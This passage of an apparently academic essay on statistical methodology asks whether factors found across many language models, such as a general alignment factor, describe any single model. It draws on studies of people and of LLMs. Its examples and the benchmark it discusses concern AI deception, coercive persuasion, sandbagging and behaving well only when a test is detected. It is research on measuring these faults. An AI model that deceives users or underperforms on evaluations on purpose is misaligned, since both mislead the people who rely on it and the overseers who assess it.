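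In the earlier example, deception, manipulation and flattery had loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If these are only the mean loadings, and each loading has a standard deviation of 0.4 across models, the correlations are still 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30. The analyst attributes 51 per cent of the variance in deception to unique causes, but the true figure is 35 per cent, and the other 16 points come from differences in loadings. In about one model in ten, the loadings of deception and manipulation have opposite signs. Adding a fourth behaviour would not reveal these differences. All six correlations would still be products of mean loadings, so the three products of pairs of correlations that must be equal under one factor would still be equal.

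This result depends on the loadings being independent, which they may well not be in real models. Suppose an analyst measures three kinds of deception and three kinds of manipulation. In half the models, all six loadings are 0.8. In the other half, the deception loadings are 0.8 and the manipulation loadings are −0.8. The average covariance is 0.64 between any two kinds of deception or any two kinds of manipulation, but zero between a kind of deception and a kind of manipulation. A model with two uncorrelated factors fits these covariances perfectly. The analyst would report that deception and manipulation are separate dispositions, although every model has a single factor that affects both.

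Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade (2003) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability*. They applied a factor analysis from behaviour genetics, a field that separates genetic from environmental influences, to simulated differences between people. They report that such an analysis can give results "entirely unrelated" to the structure of variation within each person in the sample, although the factor patterns can still look meaningful.

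A simulation of this kind can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, because the researchers decide how much the simulated people differ. Still, the simulation and the algebra both weaken the common argument that language models must all work in the same way if a one-factor model fits well across many of them. The fit would be equally good if their loadings varied independently. If the rows are averages over many occasions, the good fit is even weaker evidence that the models work alike, because the within-model covariances hardly contribute to the data.

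### Signs of hidden differences

The usual test of fit compares the covariances implied by a factor model with the observed ones. According to Beauducel and colleagues, Kelderman and Molenaar found that this test has little power to detect differences in loadings. These differences do change the shape of the distribution. A score that is the product of a varying loading and a varying factor has more extreme values than a normally distributed score, so Kelderman and Molenaar recommend testing the observed variables for normality.

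For language models, this check can give both false positives and false negatives. Scores for a rare behaviour may be far from normal even when every model has the same loadings, and differences in loadings can leave each variable normal. In the population with loadings of 0.8 and ±0.8, each behaviour is normally distributed with the same mean and variance in every model, so it is also normally distributed in the population. Only the joint distribution of the two behaviours is not normal. Models with an extreme deception score tend to have an extreme manipulation score in one direction or the other, and the squared scores correlate at 0.41 although the scores are uncorrelated.

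Analysts can also look for differences in loadings directly. *Testing for heterogeneous factor loadings using mixtures of confirmatory factor analysis models* (2010) uses simulated data to examine whether mixture models can identify groups that have the same means but different loadings. Beauducel and colleagues try to estimate each individual's loading from a single row of data by repeating the factor analysis without that individual and seeing how the loadings change. They call their solution tentative, and the smallest samples in their simulation have 150 individuals, while Petrova and Burden have only 24 models. With one row per model, analysts also can't tell whether a model that manipulates very little is low on the factor or whether its manipulation barely depends on the factor.

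The same ambiguity affects claims about where a model stands on a factor. Beauducel and colleagues use the example of intelligence to explain individual loadings. The factor score is a person's intellectual capacity, and the loading is how much the person uses that capacity for a particular task. Someone with a low loading may solve the task by other means. An ordinary factor score gives a behaviour the same weight for everyone, so when loadings differ, it correlates less well with the factor it is meant to estimate. If a model's manipulation loading is negative, the scoring rule will count a low manipulation score as evidence of honesty when it is evidence of dishonesty.

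Variances can differ between individuals as well. Molenaar (2003), in *State Space Techniques in Structural Equation Modeling*, discusses this problem in classical test theory, which treats a person's score on a test as a true score plus an error. A test's reliability is the share of the variance across people that comes from true scores. In the population of models above, this is 4/5 = 0.8 for a single occasion. A standard formula, the Kelley estimator, uses the reliability to pull an observed score towards the population mean:

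estimated true score = 0.8 × observed score + 0.2 × population mean

Suppose the population mean for deception is 4 and one model scores 9 in every conversation. Its true score is 9, but the formula corrects this to 8. The correction is sensible when a single score is all we know about an individual, because a very high score is often partly luck. Molenaar objects that it treats a perfectly consistent individual the same as an erratic one. We can only tell which kind an individual is by observing it repeatedly.

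Averaging can hide structure even when all the observations come from one individual. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, describe the single person as the smallest subgroup of a varied population, but add that a person's own structure may also change over time. A model's two loadings could both be 0.8 when it chats with customers, but 0.8 and −0.8 when it carries out tasks on its own. If the company pooled equal numbers of chats and tasks, P-technique would give a correlation of zero. The company would have to analyse the chats and tasks separately to see the factor.

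## What studies of people have found

To measure how far people depart from ergodicity, researchers need many people who each answer the same questions on many occasions. Such studies are still uncommon, but some now exist for emotions, personality, physical states and cognitive ability.

### The same data in two directions

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus reanalysed six samples from the United States and the Netherlands. In one sample, 43 people with anxiety or depressive disorders and 35 healthy people rated their symptoms from 0 to 100, four times a day for 30 days. Another contained heart activity recordings from 69 people, with an average of 925 observations each. The other four contained measurements of pleasant and unpleasant feelings in groups of 63 to 535 people.

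The researchers computed means, standard deviations and correlations over each person's occasions. They then combined one observation from each person into a cross-section, repeated this for many occasions, and computed the same statistics across the people in each cross-section. For each pair of symptoms, data from the 78 people who rated their symptoms gave 78 within-person correlations and 78 between-person correlations.

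The means agreed for 14 of the 15 variables. In a complete table of people by occasions, the average of the people's averages must equal the average of the occasions' averages, so this agreement doesn't show that any particular person's mean is near the group's. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) plots weekly symptoms over three years for 267 people who were depressed at the start, and very few of them follow the average course.

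The within-person standard deviations that Fisher and colleagues report are between 3.8 and 13.2 times the between-person ones. These ratios are poor evidence that scores vary more within people than between them, because the between-person figures look more like the spread of the cross-sections' averages than the spread of people on one occasion. Averaging over 83 people divides a standard deviation by √83, or about 9.1, and the ratios in the sample with 83 people are 9.25 and 9.14. The figures cannot be the ordinary spread of people on one occasion, because that spread includes both the stable differences between people and the fluctuations within them, so it should be at least as large as the fluctuations alone.

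The correlations are more informative. Each cell gives the average correlation, with the standard deviation of the correlations in brackets:

| Pair of variables | Within people | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
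| Positive and negative affect, personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative affect, depressed patients | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative affect, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Positive and negative affect, low arousal | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative affect, high arousal | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

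For fear and avoidance, the average within-person correlation is half the between-person correlation of 0.46. Some people showed no relationship, and Lundh notes that a small share had a negative correlation, so they avoided less when they were more afraid. If half of the variance in each symptom comes from stable differences between people, people's stable averages must correlate at about 0.69 to produce the observed 0.46. A person is therefore only slightly more likely to be avoidant on fearful days, even though fearful people are usually more avoidant overall.

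The make-up of this sample probably widened the gap. Patients with anxiety or depression tend to score higher than healthy people on all of these symptoms, so combining the two groups raises the correlations between people without changing the correlations within each person. All three pairs of symptoms from this sample showed large gaps.

The averages agreed much better for positive and negative affect, where four of the five comparisons differed by less than 0.1. As Adolf and Fried argue, a statistic can match in this way without ergodicity, while many individuals still differ from the average. Among the depressed patients, the within-person correlations averaged −0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.28. If these correlations were normally distributed, about one patient in eight had a positive one.

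The claim that variance is "up to four times larger" in individuals than in groups also comes from this sample. It refers to the standard deviations of the correlations, 0.28 for individuals and 0.07 for groups, not to the variance of anyone's scores. The cross-sections all contain nearly the same people, so their correlations are repeated estimates of much the same number, while each within-person correlation describes a different person. The wider spread of the within-person correlations therefore suggests that the population is not homogeneous. It also shows that a group correlation can be estimated precisely and still be a poor guide to any individual.

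Studies of cortisol, a stress hormone, show a similar pattern. People with mood disorders have higher cortisol on average, but Zuidersma and colleagues cite a study that analysed 30 people individually and found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

### Factors found person by person

Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998), in *The Big Five as states*, asked 22 students to rate themselves on 30 items every day for 90 days. The items measured the Big Five, the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness that R-technique studies have often found. Molenaar and Campbell factor-analysed daily Big Five ratings one person at a time, apparently using the same students' data. According to Lundh, they found that each person's ratings needed two, three or four factors, and that the items' loadings also differed from person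 to person. Molenaar and Campbell concluded that the Big Five structure does not generalise to the variation within each person.

That conclusion seems right, but the result doesn't show why people's data needed fewer than five factors. Ninety days is a short period for estimating the 435 correlations among 30 items. Some traits, such as conscientiousness, may also hardly change in three months, in which case P-technique would not detect them.

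Strohacker and colleagues' study of readiness to exercise found a similar pattern with a shorter questionnaire. In the group analysis of 572 gym users, the twelve items formed four clear factors: health and fitness, fatigue, vitality, and physical discomfort. Of the 29 people analysed individually, 2 had four factors, 11 had three, 14 had two and 2 had one.

The factors merged in different ways across people. In seven people, the vitality items joined the health and fitness items, while fatigue and discomfort stayed separate. In three others, vitality joined fatigue, while health and fitness stayed separate. So a rating of "energetic" would help to predict a rating of "fit" on the same occasion in the first group, but would probably be less useful in the second.

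One weakness of this comparison, which the six samples above do not share, is that the two analyses used different people in different settings. The 572 gym users answered on their way in to exercise, while the other 29 people answered at fixed times of day wherever they were. Between-person structure can vary with the setting and the items. In an earlier survey that students answered in a classroom, with more items about mood, the health and fitness factor explained 2 per cent of the variance, compared with 29 per cent at the gym.

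### A hundred days of cognitive tests

The most thorough comparison of whole structures is *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020). In this study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks in about 100 sessions over six months. Three tasks tested perceptual speed, three tested episodic memory (such as recalling lists of words), and three tested working memory (such as keeping track of numbers as they change). Everyone also did the tasks before and after the daily sessions, and the between-person correlations come from those results.

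To compare two correlation matrices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one matrix stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical. The units have no everyday meaning, but several comparisons from the study give a sense of scale:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| The between-person structure and a version with three unrelated abilities | 0.80 |
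| Individuals and the between-person structure, expected if everyone shared that structure | 0.85 |
| Between-person structures before and after the daily sessions | 4.15 |
| Individuals and the between-person structure before the sessions, average | 5.90 |
| One individual and another, average | 6.84 |
| The between-person structure and a version with a single ability | 11.36 |

The average individual was far from the between-person structure, and the confidence interval for even the closest person's distance, 1.93 to 4.03, excluded the 0.85 expected by chance. Half a year of practice moved the between-person structure itself by 4.15, more than two thirds of the average distance between individuals and the group. Schmiedek and colleagues still think practice is unlikely to explain the result, because individuals were even further from the structure after practice, at 9.77.

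Scores on all nine tasks correlate positively between people, which psychologists attribute to a general factor called *g*. The researchers measured its strength by how evenly the tasks contributed to the first principal component, on a scale where 3 means that all nine contributed equally. The strength was 2.93 between people and 2.08 within them. The within-person figure fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends from each person's scores. Someone who did unusually well on one task on a given day did not reliably do well on the rest. Much of the general factor within people therefore seems to come from gradual changes such as practice, which can raise scores on many tasks together.

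Schmiedek and colleagues suggest several reasons why correlations between tasks can differ within a person and between people. On a stressful day, for example, a person might keep up her effort on the tasks she likes and neglect the others, so that her scores on some tasks correlate negatively from day to day. Over the years, she may improve at all of them, which contributes to a positive correlation between people.

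The researchers also tested how well each structure predicts performance. They predicted each person's daily score on each task from that day's scores on the other eight. They took the regression weights from the person's own correlations, the average within-person correlations or the between-person correlations. A person's own weights predicted best and the between-person weights worst. After the researchers removed the trends, the between-person weights did no better on almost every task than predicting the person's average. But the between-person weights did best at predicting differences between people.

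The test somewhat overstates how well the personal weights predict, because they came from the same days that they predicted. With eight predictors and about 100 days, even random numbers would appear to explain about 8 per cent of the variance. This bias does not affect the between-person weights, whose poor performance is the more important result for anyone who wants to use a group structure to follow one individual.

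The two levels also had clear similarities. When the researchers averaged the within-person correlations over all 101 people, the same hierarchical model, with three abilities under a general factor, fitted both levels well. Working memory had a loading of 1.00 on the general factor both between and within people, so it was statistically the same as the general factor at both levels. The loadings of the perceptual speed and working memory tasks on their own abilities were also fairly similar, as long as the trends stayed in the data. Averaging hides large differences between individuals, but this much agreement would be surprising if the two levels were unrelated.

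### Measurement error, restricted range and short series

Measurement error can make two identical structures look different. An observed correlation shrinks as the share of the variance that comes from error grows. This share is often larger within a person than across people, because people tend to differ from one another more than any one of them fluctuates. Suppose that the true correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure is 0.94 both between and within people. Suppose also that stable differences between people have a variance of 3, each person's fluctuations a variance of 1, and the error in each score a variance of 1. The correlation across people on one occasion is then 0.94 × 4/5 = 0.75, and the correlation within a person is 0.94 × 1/2 = 0.47. These match the averages in the first row of the table of correlations, so error could have produced the gap, though the example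 doesn't show that it did.

Data can partly settle whether a fluctuation is error. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* distinguishes random variability from structured variability, such as being more outgoing in familiar company than among strangers. Only structured variability can produce a factor. The cognitive study provides strong evidence on this point because each session contained several blocks of trials for every task. In an earlier analysis, the researchers found that performance varied more between days than the variation within a day could explain, so the daily scores were not just noise.

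A restricted range has a similar effect. In the exercise study, one person gave the same rating for "achy" on every occasion and another gave the same rating for "fit", so the researchers had to drop these items from those two people's analyses. The other participants' ratings also fluctuated to very different degrees, with average standard deviations from 0.60 to 2.24 on the seven-point scale. Two weeks may be too short for some people's fitness to change noticeably, and a year of data might reveal an additional factor.

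Short series of measurements exaggerate the differences between people. If everyone had the same true correlation of 0.30 and researchers measured each person on 50 independent occasions, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between about 0.02 and 0.53. Moods also carry over from one occasion to the next, which makes the estimates less precise. If half of each deviation from a person's average carries over, 50 occasions give about as much information as 30 independent ones.

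Analyses of short series can also miss factors. Strohacker and colleagues decided how many factors to keep by comparing the size of each with what random data would produce. The fourth factor in the group analysis had a size of 0.54, well above the threshold of 0.14. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so with 50 rows instead of 572 it would be about 0.5, and a fourth factor of the same strength could easily fall below it. The researchers cite a simulation in which 50 occasions recovered much the same pattern of loadings as 300, though less precisely. This supports their estimates of the loadings more than their count of the factors.

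Chance does not explain all of the differences between people. After Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over between occasions, the correlations between fear and avoidance still had a standard deviation of 0.21 across people. With about 130 observations per person, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.08, which leaves about 0.19 for other differences. Removing carry-over had a much larger effect on the correlations between heart rate and its variation with breathing. It reduced their standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.13, but it also moved the average within-person correlation from −0.35 to −0.18, further from the between-person correlation of −0.39. Whether within-person and between-person correlations agree can therefore depend on whether the analyst includes slow changes.

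Results within people therefore often differ from results between people, but not by a standard amount that researchers could use to correct a between-person result. Average correlations between positive and negative affect were often close at the two levels, while those among symptoms of anxiety and depression were far apart. The direction of the difference also varies. The general factor in cognitive tests was weaker within people than between them, whereas several aspects of readiness to exercise that were separate between people merged within them. Nobody could have worked out these results from the between-person data alone. They also give no estimate of how far a factor found across language models will hold within one, which researchers would have to measure by observing individual models repeatedly.

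## What counts as one individual and one occasion for a language model

To observe one model repeatedly, a researcher has to decide what counts as one model and what separates one observation from the next. This is rarely a problem in studies of people, because a person has one body and lives through one day after another. A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run in thousands of conversations at once under different instructions. Its developer can also replace the weights without changing the product's name.

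In the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026, first released in July 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on the statistical unit. Benchmarks usually treat each model as one individual. Some researchers treat a model as a population and compare the distribution of its answers with the distribution across people. Others use prompts to create personas, which are characters with their own traits. Sühr and colleagues accept that different choices may suit different evaluations, but want researchers to define the unit explicitly and justify it. Much of measurement theory requires a test to be calibrated on a population, and identifying that population requires knowing what its members are.

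### Candidates for the individual

There are at least five candidates. Several include a system prompt, the standing instruction that a company places before every conversation.

| Candidate | What stays fixed | What can vary between occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the trained numbers | system prompt, tools, persona, conversation |
| Weights with a system prompt and tools | the weights and the company's setup | customer, situation, persona |
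| Persona | a character, such as a helpful assistant | conversation, and possibly the weights |
| Running instance | the weights and one conversation | turns or steps within the conversation |
| Product | the name | everything else, including the weights |

Philosophers have compared similar candidates to find out which, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to language models. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that he rejects the model partly because the same weights behave so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits them all. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a provider may process successive messages in different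 data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin consider the running instance a stronger candidate for the individual than the model or the hardware. A model processes a conversation token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each token it retrieves information it computed at earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, 64,000 such links connect the prediction made at the 101st token to the first 100 tokens. They regard this as a much richer connection than the transcript alone. They also take seriously two kinds of persona as candidates, one confined to a single conversation and one that recurs across all of a model's conversations.

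Factor analysis requires a rule for deciding which rows of data belong to the same individual, but not an answer to the question about minds. The right rule depends on the claim the analyst wants to make.

### The individual in a claim about a deployed model

The company with the customer-service model wants to know what its model will do in future conversations. A running instance is too short-lived to be the subject of that question, because it ends when the customer leaves. The company also doesn't need to know how the same weights behave under other companies' instructions. A claim about "the deployed model's goals" is therefore a claim about the weights together with the system prompt and tools. This combination is a variant, a version of one base model produced by a prompt, examples or further training.

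The settings of the service are also part of this individual. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that users always deal with a service that combines the model's weights with system prompts and default settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.

A claim about the assistant persona would leave out any conversation in which the model dropped that persona, and the company may care most about those. A claim about the product would hold only until the next update. A developer may have good reason to make a claim about the weights, for example that training has given them a goal that persists under any system prompt, but it would then have to observe the model's behavior under many system prompts.

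This choice can change the result of a P-technique analysis. Suppose many companies use the same weights with different system prompts. Across the deployments, average scores for deception and manipulation each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. Within each deployment, both scores have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. An analyst who treats the weights as the individual and pools conversations from all the deployments will find a correlation of 3/5 = 0.6, while one who studies only one company's customer-service deployment will find a correlation of zero. Both could say they had analysed one model, but only the second result describes the model as that company uses it.

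### Candidates for the occasion

The simplest way to get many occasions is to give the model the same prompt repeatedly. The answers differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. Haase and colleagues note that they can differ even when the model is set to always choose the most probable token, because of how the hardware processes requests in parallel. Repeated samples can reveal a covariance between behaviours, for instance if answers that begin with a lie tend to go on to pressure the customer. But the circumstances never change, so repeated samples can't show whether the model adapts its behaviour to them, which is part of the definition of a goal.

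Researchers can also vary the wording of a prompt while keeping the task the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures random variation and variation from wording separately. For each model and question, it takes the standard deviation of answers over 10 random seeds with one wording, and then over 30 wordings with the randomness set as low as possible. *Brittlebench* (2026) has only one run for each item and wording, so it cannot separate random variation from the effect of wording, and it treats its estimate of that effect as an upper bound.

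A claim about goals requires occasions with different stakes. For example, one customer might ask about opening hours, while another asks about a fault that could cost the company a sale.

Each turn in a conversation is also an occasion, as is each step a model takes when it carries out a task as an agent. These occasions come in a fixed order and each can affect the next, so results from isolated prompts may not carry over to them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that a system may do well in a single exchange and still behave badly over a long collaboration.

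If the weights are part of the individual, each version of a product is a new individual, even if the name stays the same. Factor-analyzing a table with one row per successive version is then R-technique on closely related models, although the table looks like a time series.

### Variance depends on the situations

A model has a within-model variance or covariance only for a given distribution of situations, meaning a list of possible situations and how often each occurs.

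Suppose that a model's deception and manipulation scores both average 1 in routine conversations and 5 in conversations where the truth could cost a sale. Around these averages, each score has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If a share p of conversations are of the costly kind, then

variance of each behaviour = 1 + 16p(1 − p)

covariance = 16p(1 − p)

| Share of conversations where the truth is costly | Within-model correlation |
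|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.14 |
| 10 per cent | 0.59 |
| 50 per cent | 0.80 |

The model is the same in every row. A safety test in which half the situations are costly would give a correlation of 0.80, while the company's own records might give 0.14. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to the mix of conversations it was calculated from.

Haase and colleagues' results show how much the variation within models depends on what counts as an occasion. They gave 12 models 10 prompts that all asked for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model. For the originality of the ideas, differences between models accounted for 41 per cent of the variance, differences between prompts for 36 per cent, combinations of model and prompt for 12 per cent, and repeated sampling for 11 per cent. The variation within models is therefore 11 per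 cent of the total if the occasions are repeated samples of one prompt, and 59 per cent if they also include changes of prompt. For the number of ideas, these figures are 34 and 49 per cent. A wider range of tasks could have given very different figures.

Which errors averaging reduces also depends on the study's design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, wordings and repetitions as random samples, so averaging over more of them reduces their contribution to the error. But averaging over more items does not reduce the effect of a setting that stays fixed, such as the scoring method. Similarly, a thousand more routine conversations would not show how the company's model behaves when telling the truth has a downside.

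### Stationarity and homogeneity

If a model has fixed weights, a fixed system prompt and no memory between conversations, and situations arrive at random from an unchanging distribution, then every conversation starts from the same state and its scores are drawn independently from the same distribution. The series of scores is therefore stationary. Molenaar's main reasons for doubting stationarity in people, such as learning and development, don't apply.

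The running instances are also homogeneous, because they all have the same weights and prompt. A factor analysis of 1,000 instances running at the same moment would therefore give the same result, apart from chance, as one of 1,000 successive conversations. The process is ergodic for copies of one deployment. So when the weights are fixed and the conversations are independent, Molenaar's argument depends on differences between models, not on change within them.

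Sühr and colleagues argue that such differences are likely to affect measurement, and that researchers cannot assume measurement invariance between models, which means that test scores relate to the underlying factor in the same way in each model. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on law could raise a model's average score considerably, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen. Their argument is based on how developers train models, not on measurements of how much loadings differ.

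Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few pretrained models. Loadings may be similar among models that share a base but differ between families, so a large sample may not contain many independent individuals.

A model that runs on someone else's servers is not necessarily stationary. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Performance across the 6,930 answers showed no overall trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the ten-answer averages. They would account for only about 2 per cent of the variance in single answers, because single answers vary much more at random than averages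 do.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model, though they did not observe this directly. If they are right, even a dated version name does not guarantee fixed weights. Their study covers a single physics problem, so it does not show whether behaviours such as deception follow similar cycles.

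Memory, long runs and updates can break stationarity in other ways:

- A model that keeps notes on its customers may behave differently as the notes accumulate. Instances with different notes may also come to differ from one another, so the copies are no longer homogeneous.
- In a long run, the model's situation at step 500 depends on its first 499 steps, so its scores need not have the same distribution as at step 5.
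- An update can change the averages and the loadings overnight.

Suppose an update lowers a model's average scores for deception and manipulation from 4 to 2 each. Within each version, both scores have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. An analyst who pools equal numbers of conversations from before and after the update will find a correlation of 0.5. This correlation comes from the change in training, since neither version tends to manipulate more in the conversations where it deceives more.

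### Path dependence

Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, also describes language models as non-ergodic, but for a different reason, path dependence. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the characters introduced at the start of a story limit what can happen later. In this argument, the individual is a single text and the occasions are its tokens. Molenaar's argument, applied to factors found across models, concerns whole models observed over many conversations.

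Either kind of non-ergodicity can occur without the other. In a population of identical copies, each conversation may depend heavily on its opening, but statistics taken over many conversations will be the same for every copy. A population of models with different averages is not ergodic, even if none of their conversations are path-dependent.

Path dependence is also not enough to make a process non-ergodic. Some early difference must have a permanent effect. If nine tenths of each fluctuation in a score carries over to the next step, every score depends on earlier ones, but only about half a per cent of a fluctuation remains after 50 steps. The long-run average is therefore the same wherever the series began.

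No such permanent effect is possible in an idealised text generator that sees only a limited number of preceding tokens and always gives every possible token some chance of coming next. Such a generator can get from any passage to any other, so if its texts continued forever, they would all have the same long-run averages. Real conversations end long before their averages could converge, and many systems exclude improbable tokens altogether. An early choice can therefore influence the whole of a real conversation, which matters when the occasions are turns or steps.

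### How variation divides among models

Measuring how much models differ requires giving the same situations to all of them more than once. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, giving 74.9 million ratings in total. The researchers divided each rating into five parts:

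rating = overall mean + word effect + model effect + model-by-word effect + residual

The word effect is the part of a rating that all the models share. The model effect is one model's tendency to give higher or lower ratings in general, and the model-by-word effect is its tendency to rate a particular word higher or lower than those two effects predict. The residual is the difference between repetitions.

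On average, the word effect accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance and the model-by-word effect for 16.9 per cent. The model-by-word share ranged from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. The remaining 51 per cent came from general bias and variation between repetitions.

On these average figures, about a third (16.9 out of 49.0) of the repeatable word-to-word variation within a model is specific to that model. This is strong evidence against homogeneity, since identical models would have no model-by-word effect. It is weaker evidence about loadings, because a loading describes how several behaviours vary together, and each of these analyses covers only one scale.

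Kriegmair and Wulff found that a model's peculiar reactions on one scale were easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 scales than from those of other models. So a model's peculiarities on different scales are related, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the same scales are related in every model. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether these peculiarities persist when words appear in context or predict any other behaviour.

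The division can be quite different with other material. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares several models' scores for the same texts, attributes 34.4 per cent of the variance to the texts, 33.4 per cent to general differences between the models, and 32.2 per cent to model-by-text variation. The last figure is not directly comparable with the 16.9 per cent because the analysis does not separate out random variation between repetitions.

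In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 items in all, five times in English and five times in Chinese, and compared whole profiles. Profiles from the same model were much closer to one another than to profiles from other models. A classifier trained on four of the five repetitions identified the model behind the remaining one about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Two models from the same company could have nearly the same profile, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, or clearly different ones, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version did.

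The distances within models are small partly because of the choice of occasions. Every repetition used the same items, and the researchers sent each item as a separate request with no conversation history. Within one language, the distances therefore mostly measure random variation in answers to identical questions. Changing the language moved the profiles further apart, raising some scores and lowering others within the same model. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on the other, its best accuracy was 78 per cent in one direction and 73 per cent in the other. Changing the instructions also altered some answers, but the researchers used the second set of instructions about two months later, so changes to the models may have contributed.

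Repeating a questionnaire can also make a dataset look more informative about individual models than it is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 25 models that each answered 240 items in 15 runs. When the researchers averaged each model's runs into one row and repeated the analysis, the five factors hardly changed, with a similarity of at least 0.990 on a measure where 1 means proportional loadings. Averaging removed all variation within models, so the original factors must have come almost entirely from differences between them. The 375 runs were still a sample of only 25 individuals, and pooling them did not reveal the structure within any one model.

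## Factors found across many language models

Most factor analyses of language models use R-technique, with one row of data per model. Researchers have used it to study how models behave under pressure, their ability at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and their personality.

### The general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, each targeting one of 37 behaviours. The behaviours fall into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to adversarial inputs, corrigibility (accepting human correction and oversight) and scheming. Many scenarios last several turns and increase the pressure if the model holds firm. In one, a user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that famous start-ups lost money too, and then mentions the $2 million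 he raised for his last company. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the model shows exactly the fault being tested) to 5 (it handles the situation perfectly).

A principal component analysis compared 24 models on 37 behaviours, excluding 27 scenarios on which every model got the same score. Of the 666 correlations between behaviours, 95.3 per cent were positive, and the mean correlation was 0.54. The first component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variance and the second for 7.8 per cent. In random data of the same size, the first component accounts for more than 14 per cent of the variance only about one time in twenty. Factor analysis would give a slightly lower figure than 60.2 per cent, but with 37 behaviours the difference is about one percentage point.

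Petrova and Burden consider the structure robust because several indicators agree: the comparison with random data, the variance explained, the share of positive correlations, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha measures how consistently a set of items ranks the same individuals. But all of these indicators come from the same correlations, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. For standardised scores, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and their mean correlation, r̄:

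α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.54, alpha is 0.98. It would still be 0.90 with a mean correlation of only 0.20, so a high alpha does little to show whether there is one factor or several.

The behaviours with the highest loadings involve misleading or pressuring people. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.963 and coercive persuasion 0.907, which implies a correlation of about 0.87 between them. A company choosing among suppliers could therefore predict a model's rank on one fairly well from its record on the other. Loadings are much lower for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), at 0.232, and evaluation awareness (behaving properly when the model detects a test), at 0.365. Restricted range may partly explain these low loadings, because both behaviours averaged 4.83 out of 5, which leaves little variation between models.

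A judge that favoured certain models would raise their scores on every behaviour and so help to create a general component. To check for this, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the conversations that Claude Opus 4.5 had judged. All three rated Claude models above the others, Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.34 points, GPT-5.2 by 0.39 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.35. This is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 did not favour its own family, but the check would not reveal a preference that all three judges share, for instance for replies that sound careful.

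Human raters agreed well with the judge's scores, with a correlation of 0.84 over 50 conversations. They agreed much less about which of the listed faults had occurred, with a score of 0.11 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A low score for coercive persuasion may therefore sometimes reflect a different fault.

### Which way self-preservation is scored

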